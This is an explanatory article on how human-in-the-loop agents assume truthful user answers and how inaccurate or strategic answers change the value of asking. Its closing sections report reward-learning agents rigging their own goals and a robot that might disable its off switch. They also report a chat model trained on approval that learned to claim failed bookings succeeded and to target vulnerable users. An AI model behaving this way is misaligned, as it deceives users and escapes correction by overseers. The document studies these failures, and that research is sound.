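# Truthful user answers as an assumption in human-in-the-loop agents, and what inaccurate or strategic answers do

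## What does an agent assume when it asks a user a question?

A human-in-the-loop agent is a program or robot that acts by itself but can ask a person for information, advice or approval along the way. Examples include a coding assistant that stops to ask which time zone defines a business day and an office robot that asks the nearest employee where it is. The person often knows something the agent needs, and asking may be the easiest way to get it. But asking only helps if the answer is right, and many designs assume that it is. Under this truthful-answer assumption, a user may not always respond, but any answer the user gives is correct.

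An agent buying parts for a procurement manager might have four quotes, with delivery times of 4, 8, 12 and 16 days. It must pick the cheapest supplier that delivers in time, but nobody has told it what "in time" means. It can search old orders for the limit, guess, or ask the manager. This last option, the ask action, interrupts the manager and may make the agent wait. Whether the agent should ask depends on the value of asking, which is the expected gain from having the answer minus the burden of getting it. That value depends on how far the agent's designer trusts the answer.

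### Silence and error

A question can fail because the user doesn't reply or because the reply is wrong. In *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) treat these separately, defining availability as the probability that a person responds and accuracy as the probability that a response is correct. Someone with availability 0.7 and accuracy 0.5 gives the right answer 35% of the time, a wrong answer 35% of the time, and no answer 30% of the time.

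When a user doesn't answer, the agent can detect this and go back to searching, so low availability mostly wastes time. Low accuracy leads to mistakes that the agent has no reason to suspect, because a wrong answer looks exactly like a right one.

A designer can include either number in a model and leave out the other. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, some earlier robot planners left out both and relied on an "oracle", a helper who is always available and always right. If a designer drops only the assumption that the helper is always available, the model describes a user who is often absent but never wrong.

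### How published work states the assumption

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study such a user in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, which is also the source of the purchasing example. In their model, several agents share one human, who is available in each period with probability *a* (as low as 0.25 in their experiments) and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep searching while its question is pending, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Once the human replies, they treat the missing requirement as permanently resolved, "because answers are correct".

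They make this assumption to separate timing and capacity from the reliability of retrieval, which is sensible for a study of queues. They also call the assumption "consistent with behavioral research", citing a single study, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022).

People in that study often answered incorrectly. The working-paper version, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), reports how well subjects and an image-recognition network sorted the same 100 pictures into ten classes. The network alone got 77% right. People alone averaged 71.7%, with individuals ranging from 31% to 100%. When pictures the network classified with low confidence went to a person, the pair reached 87%. In a second experiment, subjects also rated their own certainty, and even the answers with the highest certainty rating were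 right only 87% of the time.

So the study supports asking fallible people, and it also shows why asking them worked. The network handed over a picture only when its estimated chance of being right fell below 71.7%, the average human score. Had the researchers set human accuracy at 100% and applied no penalty for asking, the network would have handed over every picture for which it estimated its chance of being right at below 100%. The pair's accuracy would then have fallen towards 71.7%, below what the network managed alone. A manager stating her own delivery limit is better placed to answer correctly than a stranger telling dog breeds apart, so 71.7% is not an estimate of her accuracy, but nothing in the study justifies putting it at 100%. Elsewhere in their paper, Wang and colleagues cite the study for its actual finding that results depend on who delegates to whom and on how well people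 judge their own abilities.

Their robustness test could not vary answer accuracy because the model has no input for it. They gave their planning method wrong values for three other inputs: the chance that the records contain the requirement, the chance that a search then finds it, and the human's availability. The method's average cost above the optimum rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, and the worst single case rose from 1.76% to 10.26%.

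The case study with language-model agents has the same gap. Each search gave an agent a packet of six documents, including outdated revisions, drafts and a supplier's own recommendation, and the agents correctly rejected all 276 packets that lacked the binding limit. The human was a script that returned the true limit. The agents therefore showed that they could spot a superseded figure in a file, but the study did not test whether they could spot one that a manager quoted from memory. Wang and colleagues do list the assumption of correct answers among their model's limitations, but the extension they sketch would add guesses and faulty searches and does not mention inaccurate human answers.

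In robotics a formal guarantee has rested on the same assumption. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask. Someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The method then runs as follows:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "not listed here". The model attaches a confidence to each.
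2. The program keeps only the options above a cut-off. It has set this cut-off beforehand on 400 labelled examples, so that the surviving options include the correct one with a chosen probability, say 85%. The statistical technique is known as conformal prediction.
3. If one option survives, the robot carries it out. If several do, it shows them to a person, who picks the correct one or, if it is missing, halts the robot.

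Ren and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the choice of the 400 examples, the robot then completes at least 85% of its tasks. The proof holds "under the assumption of accurate human help": with a perfect helper, the robot fails only when the correct option was left off its list. If the helper instead chooses wrongly one time in ten, and the robot asks in half of its tasks, up to 5% of all tasks fail because of the helper's mistakes, and the guarantee drops from 85% to 80%. The helper must also be available and notice when the right option is missing, which is arguably harder than picking it from a list.

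Work on language-model agents often builds the assumption of truthful answers into the simulated user, a program that plays the user when researchers train or test an agent. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants and asks a question only when the expected improvement to its next action outweighs the burden of asking. The user is a second language model that is given the true intent and answers from it, so the results apply to users who know what they want and say so. On a set of household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained specially for the job, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

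REVOIR's mathematics doesn't require such a user. After each reply, the assistant multiplies the weight of each guess about the user's intent by the probability that a user with that intent would have replied that way, and a designer could build an error rate into this probability. To make the simulation more realistic, the experimenters gave the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulator, but the simulator still had access to the user's true intent.

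In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the experimenters remove essential information from a task and give the agent a tool for asking the user. When the agent calls the tool, the simulated user returns the removed text. This user cannot give a wrong answer and, as far as the description goes, cannot misunderstand the question either, because it returns the same text however the agent phrases its request.

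### Why designers make it

The first reason is mathematical and depends on the standard model for acting under uncertainty, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent cannot see the state of the world. Each time it acts, it receives a reward or penalty, along with an observation that gives some evidence about the state but may mislead. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each belief.

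Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, illustrate this with a classic puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the treasure, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. An agent that starts at fifty-fifty and hears the tiger on the left should believe with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door would then earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so the agent should listen again. If the second sound agrees with the first, the probability rises to about 0.97 and opening the door is worth about +6.7.

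If the agent in the tiger problem hears perfectly, it can listen once and open the other door, with no uncertainty left to reason about. Assuming that users answer truthfully simplifies the design in the same way, because the agent can treat each answer as a fact. This can save a lot of computation, since exact planning in a POMDP quickly becomes unmanageable. Even in the tiger problem, the number of conditional plans to consider can grow from 3 with one step left to 27 with two and 2,187 with three.

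A person's answer is harder to handle than the tiger's growl in one respect. The agent in the puzzle makes up for unreliable hearing by listening twice, but Rosenthal and colleagues point out that asking the same person again will not produce a different observation. For example, a manager who misremembers the limit will give the same wrong answer a minute later.

In the purchasing model, assuming truthful answers keeps the number of states finite. Each requirement is either unresolved, waiting for an answer or resolved. A task with two units of other work and a cap of three searches then has at most 36 states, and four such tasks together have up to about 1.7 million, which is already hard for an exact method to handle. If answers could be wrong, "resolved" would no longer be a final state. The agent would have to track the probability that the requirement it had received was false and decide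 whether to check it.

A second reason to assume truthful answers, given by Wang and colleagues, is that a study of one question should hold the others fixed. A third is that false answers would make an agent's score harder to interpret. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can draw out facts that a planner needs, such as that one vehicle must be back at the depot by 10:00. An optimisation program, given all the facts, works out the best possible plan and scores the agent's plan against it. If the user had given false facts, a low score would no longer show that the agent had questioned the user poorly.

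This third reason is weaker than it looks, because a tester who knows the truth can mark a plan even if the user doesn't answer truthfully. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a correct description of each planning problem for marking and varies what the simulated user says about it. The user's information may be complete, partial, uncertain, wrongly retrieved, conflicting or unavailable. The truthful-answer assumption covers complete information and, because it allows for silence, unavailable information.

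### Four kinds of bad answer

The simplest departure from the assumption is an honest mistake. Suppose the manager's real limit is ten days, but she remembers an earlier order and says fourteen. The agent then picks the twelve-day supplier.

Omission is different, because everything she says may be true. She answers "ten days" and does not mention that the warehouse is closed on day eight, so the agent books the eight-day supplier and the delivery arrives when the warehouse is closed. Such an answer can count as perfectly accurate under the definition above. Tang and colleagues found this was common in sessions with 19 human participants. After an agent had proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user.

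She may also misunderstand the question. The agent counts calendar days, but she thinks in working days and answers "seven", which is nine or more calendar days. The agent then rules out suppliers that would have met her limit. She knows the right limit and meant to give it, so the remedy is to word the question more clearly.

The last kind is the strategic answer, which a user gives to influence what the agent does. The manager says six days because her favourite supplier is the only one that can deliver in four. Or she says eight because she expects deliveries to slip and wants a margin. The second motive is fairly harmless, but it still gives the agent inaccurate information.

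A single accuracy rate describes honest error reasonably well if the errors do not depend on what the agent will do with the answer, but strategic answers do depend on that. If the agent treated the stated limit as a preference to weigh against price, the manager would have less to gain from saying six and might say something else. Her accuracy therefore depends partly on the agent's decision rule, and no amount of data collected under one rule can establish what it would be under another.

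Much of the published work uses setups that exclude users who answer strategically. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues start from a game in which the user and the assistant share the same reward, so the user has no conflict of interest. They then fix the user's behaviour in advance, which turns the game into a POMDP and makes the user part of the environment. None of the six varied conditions that She and colleagues test includes a user who wants to steer the result.

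## How does the assumption change the value an agent puts on asking?

Before it asks a question, an agent can compare what it would earn by acting on what it already knows with what it would earn by acting after hearing the answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this comparison, which decision theorists worked out in the 1960s, to agents built on language models. In their formula, the value of asking is

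V(after) − V(now) − *c*

where V(now) is the expected payoff of the best action under the agent's present beliefs and *c* is the cost of the question. To find V(after), the agent goes through the answers the user might give. For each one, it works out what it would then believe and which action would be best. It then averages the payoffs of those actions, giving more weight to likelier answers.

Suppose the agent must choose between two options, A and B. The right one gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one gives 0. The agent believes that A is right with probability 0.7, and asking a question reduces the reward by 1. If it acts without asking, it picks A and gets 7 on average. If it asks a user who always answers truthfully, it always picks the right option and gets 10 − 1 = 9, so asking is worth 2.

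All of this gain comes from the 30% of cases in which the user says B. When the user says A, the agent does what it would have done anyway, so asking only lowers its payoff by 1. An answer can help, or do harm if it is false, only when it can change the agent's choice.

### When the answer may be wrong

Suppose the user names the right option with probability *q*, whichever option that is. An agent that always follows the answer earns 10*q* − 1, which is more than the 7 it would earn without asking only if *q* exceeds 0.8. At *q* = 0.6 it earns 5, so asking loses 2. The agent still calculates a gain of 2 because it assumes that *q* is 1.

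An agent that knew the user's accuracy could weigh the answer instead of always following it. When a 60%-accurate user says B, the probability that B is right is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39, by Bayes' rule, so the agent should stay with A. It should choose A whatever this user says, so if it asks anyway, it loses only the 1 for asking. The trusting agent loses another 1 by following the user's bad advice. If the user's accuracy is between 0.7 and 0.8, the agent should follow the answer once it has it, but it gains less from the answer than it loses by asking.

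Some users give answers that don't depend on the truth. If a user always says B, an agent that trusts the answer gets 3 − 1 = 2, because B is right in only 30% of cases. The table compares several users, and acting at once is worth 7 in every case.

| User | Trusting agent earns | Gain or loss from asking | An agent that knows the user's habits earns if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 9 | +2 | 9 |
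| Right 85% of the time | 7.5 | +0.5 | 7.5 |
| Right 60% of the time | 5 | −2 | 6 |
| Always says A | 6 | −1 | 6 |
| Answers by tossing a coin | 4 | −3 | 6 |
| Always says B | 2 | −5 | 6 |

The user who always says A is right 70% of the time and the one who always says B is right 30% of the time, but neither conveys any information. The second does far more damage because the trusting agent abandons its own well-founded guess.

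A single accuracy figure can also leave out which mistakes a user makes. If a user answers correctly 95% of the time when A is right but only 50% when B is right, the trusting agent picks the right option in 0.665 + 0.15 = 81.5% of cases. It earns 7.15 after the deduction for asking, slightly more than by acting at once. If the two rates are swapped, it picks correctly in only 63.5% of cases and earns 5.35. A higher error rate when A is right reduces earnings more because A is right more often.

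### When the user may not answer

Availability has a simpler effect. Let the user respond with probability *a*, and let the agent fall back on option A if no reply comes. If it pays the cost of asking either way, its gain over acting at once is

*a* × (10*q* − 7) − 1

If a truthful user responds 70% of the time, the value of asking is 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 1.1 instead of 2. The value becomes negative when the response rate *a* falls below one third, but even if the user never responds, the agent loses only the 1 deducted for asking.

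In the formula, *a* scales the term in brackets, and *q* determines whether that term is positive or negative. If the user is right 60% of the time, the bracket is −1, so a more responsive user increases the loss, from 1.5 at *a* = 0.5 to 2 at *a* = 1. A designer who models availability carefully but leaves out accuracy has therefore modelled the size of the effect without checking whether it is positive or negative.

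Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their assistant, REVOIR, with a simulated user who dismissed 20% of its questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly." REVOIR's model of the user did not include such replies, but it still gave the most correct final answers when it had to commit without later correction. In runs with one smaller model, its performance held up as the dismissal rate rose to 90%, while agents that relied on ordinary step-by-step prompting got visibly worse. These dismissals make the user less available but do not make the answers less accurate.

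### How current methods calculate the value

Dong and colleagues' method follows the formula closely. A language model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want or, in a medical task, to the diseases the patient might have. For each candidate question, which must have a fixed set of possible answers, the model predicts how the user would reply if each possibility were true. It then re-estimates the probabilities given each predicted answer and finds the best action. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

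This procedure, like REVOIR's, could allow for false answers, but the formula has no separate term for them. The calculation includes an error rate only if the language model predicts some wrong answers, for example that a patient will sometimes describe the wrong symptom.

Prompting the model to re-estimate the probabilities adds another risk. If, in the A/B example, the model becomes 95% sure of A after reading the imagined answer "A" and 95% sure of B after reading "B", it will put V(after) at 9.5 and the value of asking at 1.5. It would reach the same figure for a user who answers by tossing a coin, because the calculation depends on how confident the model becomes after reading an answer, and nothing makes that confidence match how often such answers are true.

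Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The two exceptions came when the penalty for each question was high. On a mix of animal-guessing and diagnosis games played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when the penalty was 0.05. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate forecasts should not average below zero here, because it asks only when it expects a net gain. The method therefore probably overestimated the value of asking. False answers are not necessarily the cause, since Dong and colleagues also found that the models' stated probabilities were less reliable for diagnosis than for guessing animals.

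REVOIR makes a similar calculation in open-ended language. In its question-answering tests, it uses five guesses and five draft questions. For each question, it simulates one reply per guess, updates its guesses and scores the answer it would then give. It averages these scores and subtracts a burden, which is zero up to a word limit the user sets and rises after that.

The assistant compares the value of asking with the value of acting now, which can include the chance that the user will correct a mistake afterwards. In the A/B example, if a wrong choice is reversible and correcting it lowers the payoff by 1, acting first has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, compared with 9 for asking. With Llama-3.1-8B and the highest word limit, REVOIR likewise asked fewer questions per conversation when the user could object (2.6) than when its answer was final (5.6). The benefit of acting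 first depends on truthful corrections, just as the value of asking depends on truthful answers.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also prove that, before costs, an answer can never lower the agent's expected payoff, because after hearing it the agent can still pick the action it would have picked before. The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, has the same actions available before and after the answer, and receives each answer as often as it forecasts.

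The user's accuracy affects the last of these conditions. An agent that assumes truthful answers expects to hear "B" 30% of the time, but a user who is right 60% of the time says it in 46% of cases. Because the forecast is wrong, the theorem no longer applies, and even a free answer lowers the trusting agent's payoff from 7 to 6. If the agent had forecast a 40% error rate, the theorem would apply and the answer would be worth nothing. The guarantee can therefore cover users who make mistakes, provided the agent correctly estimates how often they make them.

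### What an agent learns from its rewards

An agent can also learn the value of asking by trial and error. In a simple scheme, it estimates the reward from asking and, after each question, moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. For example, the estimate might start at 9, the value for a truthful user, before the agent encounters a user who is right 60% of the time.

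If the reward reflects the true outcome, the agent receives 9 when the answer was right and −1 when it was wrong, which averages 5. Its estimate drifts down towards 5 and on average drops below 7 after seven questions. At that point acting without asking looks better, so the agent stops asking. It then collects no more evidence, so it won't notice if the user becomes more reliable, and a chance run of wrong answers can make it stop asking a reliable user. Asking an occasional question to test the estimate would help with both problems.

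Training with a truthful simulated user doesn't correct the overestimate, because every question in training earns 9. When the agent is deployed with a user who is right 60% of the time, asking earns 5 on average. More training with the same simulator reinforces the wrong estimate, although learning from true outcomes after deployment could correct it.

An agent's overestimate of the value of asking is harder to correct when the reward is computed from the user's own answer. Suppose the user wrongly says B, the agent does B, and the scoring program counts this as a success because the agent did what the user said. The reward is again 9 every time, so experience with real, fallible users won't lower the estimate. For the purchasing agent, the scoring program would check whether the parts arrived within the limit the manager stated. The true outcome is whether they arrived before the factory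 needed them, which the agent may learn weeks later or never. If the task is a matter of taste, such as choosing a colour, the user's answer is much closer to the true outcome, and rewarding the agent for following it makes more sense.

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 programming and database tasks. Its training setup shows how easily a reward can leave out whether answers are true. Annotators removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each task and stored the correct values in a register. When an agent asks a question, a language model checks whether it concerns one of those details. If so, the tool returns the stored value, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Every substantive answer is therefore correct by construction.

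One model was trained to ask better questions with a reward of +0.3 for each question about a missing detail and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of missing details it had uncovered. On the per-question rewards alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being about a missing detail. In a task with four missing details, uncovering each one adds 0.25 to the final reward, which lowers the threshold to about 15%.

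None of these rewards depends on whether the answer was true or whether the finished program works. This did no harm in the benchmark, where a relevant question always produced a correct value. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 120 tasks of one kind. On held-out problems, it asked more relevant questions, found more of the missing details and completed more tasks. Its questioning also improved on the other kind of task. But the same rewards would train it to ask just as often if half the stored values were wrong. It learned to notice missing information and ask about it, but the training did not teach it to judge whether to believe the reply.

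Models not trained to ask tend to ask too little. Leading models of early 2026 completed 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the details from the start, but only 4–24% when details were missing and they had to decide whether to ask. GPT models in particular rarely asked and built confidently on wrong guesses. Overvaluing questions is therefore mainly a risk when models are trained to ask more. Agents like these do need to ask more, but how much more depends on how accurate their users are, so a benchmark with perfect answers can't determine the right amount.

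### What an inflated value does to behaviour

The most visible effect is that the agent asks too many questions. In the A/B example, an agent that trusts every answer asks whenever its confidence in the better option is below 90%. If the user is right 85% of the time, asking helps only when that confidence is below 75%. Between 75% and 90%, the agent interrupts the user and does worse than if it had not asked. If the user is right 60% of the time and there are two options, a question that lowers the payoff by 1 never helps, because the agent's own best guess is right at least half the time.

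An agent that takes answers at face value also does too little checking of its own. Suppose it can look up the truth in a file, which reduces its payoff by 2.5. It will never do this after asking, because it sees nothing left to find out. With the 85%-accurate user, however, the best plan is to ask, accept "A", and check the file if the user says "B", because "B" is then right only 71% of the time. This plan yields 7.65, compared with 7.5 for accepting every answer. The difference grows as users become less accurate. With the 60%-accurate user, going straight to the file yields 7.5, while trusting the answer yields 5.

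The trusting agent also becomes certain of wrong actions. When the 60%-accurate user says B, the agent puts the probability that B is right at 100%, but the real figure is 39%. Many safeguards depend on that probability. An agent that knew it was probably wrong could choose a reversible step, place a smaller order or tell the user about its doubts. The trusting agent has no reason to do any of this, so in these cases asking makes it less cautious than it was before.

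### Letting a human decide

An agent can also hand the decision itself to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise a human's payoff but is unsure what that payoff is. The robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. The human knows what the action is worth to her, and if the robot waits, she either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch. Waiting therefore amounts to asking her whether the action is a good idea.

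The A/B example fits this game if A is the proposed action and B is what happens when the human presses the switch. If switching off has a payoff of 0, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, an average of 4. A rational human allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −10, so waiting has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 = 7. That is 3 more than acting without waiting, the same gain as from a free truthful answer.

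Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, this gain is the smaller of two amounts, the expected benefit from cases where the action is good (here 7) and the expected harm from cases where it is bad (here 3). Neither amount can be negative, so waiting never hurts, and it helps whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. If the robot is certain, waiting gains nothing with a rational human and loses something with one who might err.

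All of this depends on a link between the human's response and the true payoff. Suppose she lets the action go ahead with some fixed probability *p*, whatever the action is worth. The robot then learns nothing about the payoff from her response. Waiting earns 4*p* on average, which can never exceed the 4 from acting at once. If the action were bad on average, waiting could never beat switching off. The users in the table who always say A, always say B or toss a coin behave like this, with *p* equal to 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively.

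An agent that asks a question can ignore a dubious answer, but a robot that waits for a human to decide whether to switch it off has to accept her decision as if it were correct. A mistaken human can therefore lower the payoff even if the robot knows exactly how often she errs. If she decides correctly with probability *q*, waiting earns 10*q* − 3, which beats acting only if *q* exceeds 0.7. A designer might want to accept this loss, since a switch that the robot could overrule would give little protection if the robot's own judgement was faulty.

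### Models of a human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a "noisily rational" human, who errs less often when more is at stake. She lets an action worth *U* go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is set so that she is right 80% of the time when the stakes are 10, she is right 98% of the time at stakes of 30 and only 53% of the time at stakes of 1. This pattern is favourable for the robot because errors are rare when they would do the most harm. The model probably describes hasty decisions better than false beliefs. A manager may take more care over a large order, but the order's size won't by itself correct a delivery limit she has misremembered.

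When the robot's belief about the payoff follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from waiting over the best alternative is

σ² × (average rise in the chance of approval per unit of payoff) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's approval follows the true payoff. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's decisions have little to do with what is best, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

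Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy reading of the human's preferences, and found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Because of the formula, a designer might add uncertainty to make the robot defer more often. In the tests, this did make the robot defer more, but it achieved less, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

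Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and the noise formula. Their human picks the better option with some probability, which may differ between good and bad actions. The value of waiting is then

P(good) × P(right if good) × (average gain) − P(bad) × P(wrong if bad) × (average harm)

In the A/B example, this makes waiting worth 7 times the user's accuracy when A is right, minus 3 times the user's error rate when B is right. For the earlier user, who is 95% accurate when A is right and 50% accurate when B is right, waiting is worth 5.15 before any penalty for asking, and acting is worth 4, which matches the earlier result.

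The formula multiplies average accuracies by average payoffs, so it is exact only if the human's accuracy doesn't depend on the stakes. Suppose good actions are worth 2 or 18 with equal probability, and the human approves 60% of the small ones and all of the large ones. Her average accuracy is 80% and the average gain is 10, so the formula gives an average value of 8 per good action, but the true figure is 9.6. The formula therefore undervalues waiting when the human is noisily rational, because such a human is more accurate when the stakes are higher.

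Wängberg and colleagues treat a human who errs as rationally pursuing, on that occasion, the opposite of her own interests, so that their analysis fits standard game theory. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) objects that this is counterintuitive and that the robot in such a model never learns what the human prefers. In its version, the human first tells the robot some of her preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from these comparisons, then decides whether to act, wait or do nothing. She makes mistakes because she can't reliably tell similar options apart, so she errs most often where the difference matters least, much as in the 2016 model.

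For a single choice with fixed stakes, the dispute does not affect the robot's calculation, which depends only on the probability of error. It matters more for which kinds of false answer the model can represent. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the human has no incentive to lie, which makes sense when the robot's only aim is to serve her preferences. The manager who understates her limit to favour one supplier does have an incentive to lie, because the agent is supposed to serve the company and she wants something else.

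With more than one agent, even the idea of a minimum accuracy can fail. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two robots that can each choose between two actions or ask for human supervision. The human picks the best available option with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The robots don't know whether each has one action that is best whatever the other does, or whether the best action always depends on the other's choice, as in rock-paper-scissors. For some beliefs about which of these is true, a robot asks for supervision more often as *p* falls. A likely reason is that each robot responds to the other's strategy as well as to the human's accuracy, so a less reliable human can change what the other robot does and make supervision relatively more attractive.

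In the original game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot could learn her preferences another way, it might do better to disable the switch first, gather the information and then decide for itself.

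## Can treating answers as true lead an agent to avoid or influence them?

The human in the off-switch game has preferences before the robot does anything, and her decision is evidence about them. For other agents, the answer itself sets the goal. Suppose the purchasing agent's reward is the money it saves while meeting whatever delivery limit someone gives it. The manager would say ten days and a clerk in another office would say sixteen, so the agent saves more by asking the clerk. It might also gain by waiting until the manager is in less of a hurry, or by not asking at all if the scoring program is lenient when nobody has stated a limit.

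An agent that treats answers as evidence has no such incentive. Its goal is to meet the real limit, and the clerk's answer is less useful because the clerk knows less about that limit. The proof that a free answer never lowers the expected payoff also assumes that the goal stays the same. If the answer can replace the goal with a harder one, the agent may expect to do worse after hearing it.

### A robot with two parents to ask

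*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and permanently adopts the first answer. In the experiment, a robot plays the child on a grid of twelve squares. Money is one square north of its starting point, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The robot asks a parent by entering that parent's square.

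If the robot's goal is banking, reaching the money gives a reward of 10. If its goal is medicine, reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1. Each move subtracts 0.1 under either goal. Until the robot has asked someone, its reward is the average of the two, so reaching the money gives 5 and reaching the stethoscope gives 0.5.

Suppose the robot has learned from earlier episodes that both parents would say "doctor". Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope takes three moves and earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Going straight to the money without asking earns 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, so the standard learner never asks. It records a nominal value of 4.9, but its true reward is −0.1, because money earns nothing under the "doctor" goal that both parents would have given it.

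The robot knows what its parents would say, but its goal changes only when it hears them say it. It would still skip the question and take the money if its starting mix were unequal, as long as banking had a weight above one eleventh.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this robot with a "counterfactual" learner, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if the robot went straight to her. She would say "doctor" whether or not the robot visits her, so this learner goes directly to the stethoscope and earns 0.9.

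The table shows the results for four sets of parents. The mother's answer counts as the correct goal throughout.

| What the parents would say | What the standard learner does | Its nominal value | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
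| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, "banker" or "doctor" equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the robot walks to its mother and back to hear an answer it could already predict. Going straight to the money would have been better under either goal, but without the mother's answer the money would count for only half. In the third row, it asks its father because he is closer. When the parents disagree, which happens half the time, it pursues the wrong career and earns −0.3.

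### When an agent cannot steer its own goal

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions for a process by which an agent learns its goal. The process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the goal it should expect to end up with, averaged over the possible answers. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the right goal, so the agent's actions affect only how much it finds out. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still be open to influence.

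When both parents would say "doctor", the standard robot's learning is riggable, because asking makes medicine its certain goal, while not asking leaves half the weight on banking. If all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the process is unriggable. The robot can still influence it, because its choice of parent decides its career whenever the parents disagree. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, and asking either one reveals which career is right.

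An unriggable process can still reward an agent for the opposite of what was intended. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win with that colour. Before the toss, it may swap the two goals. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it swaps, so swapping doesn't change the average. But an agent that swaps will be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

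The counterfactual learner meets both conditions because its goal depends on what the mother would say under a fixed plan, and the robot's actual route doesn't change what she would say. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to pursue a goal written in an envelope. If someone will write the goal in an hour, the agent can write it first. But if the goal is what the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent can't change it by writing the note itself.

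The method requires designers to choose the fixed plan in advance, including whose answer counts. They must also define "asking" and "parent" in ways the agent can't manipulate, and the agent must be able to estimate an answer it may never hear. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the method makes later correction harder. The method also doesn't correct honest errors. If the mother is wrong about the right career, the counterfactual learner will still pursue the one she would name.

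### Language models trained on approval

A chatbot trained on user ratings is in a similar position to the robot, because the rating is its reward and its messages affect it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training does to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. They repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users and retrained the model on those ratings.

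In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In other settings, it learned to encourage harmful choices and to agree with extreme political views.

In these tests every user's ratings could be exploited. Williams and colleagues then simulated a counselling setting in which only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from details of their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

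The experimenters built these weaknesses into the simulated users, and no real people took part. The results show that agents can learn during training to find and exploit such ratings, but they don't show how often people give them.

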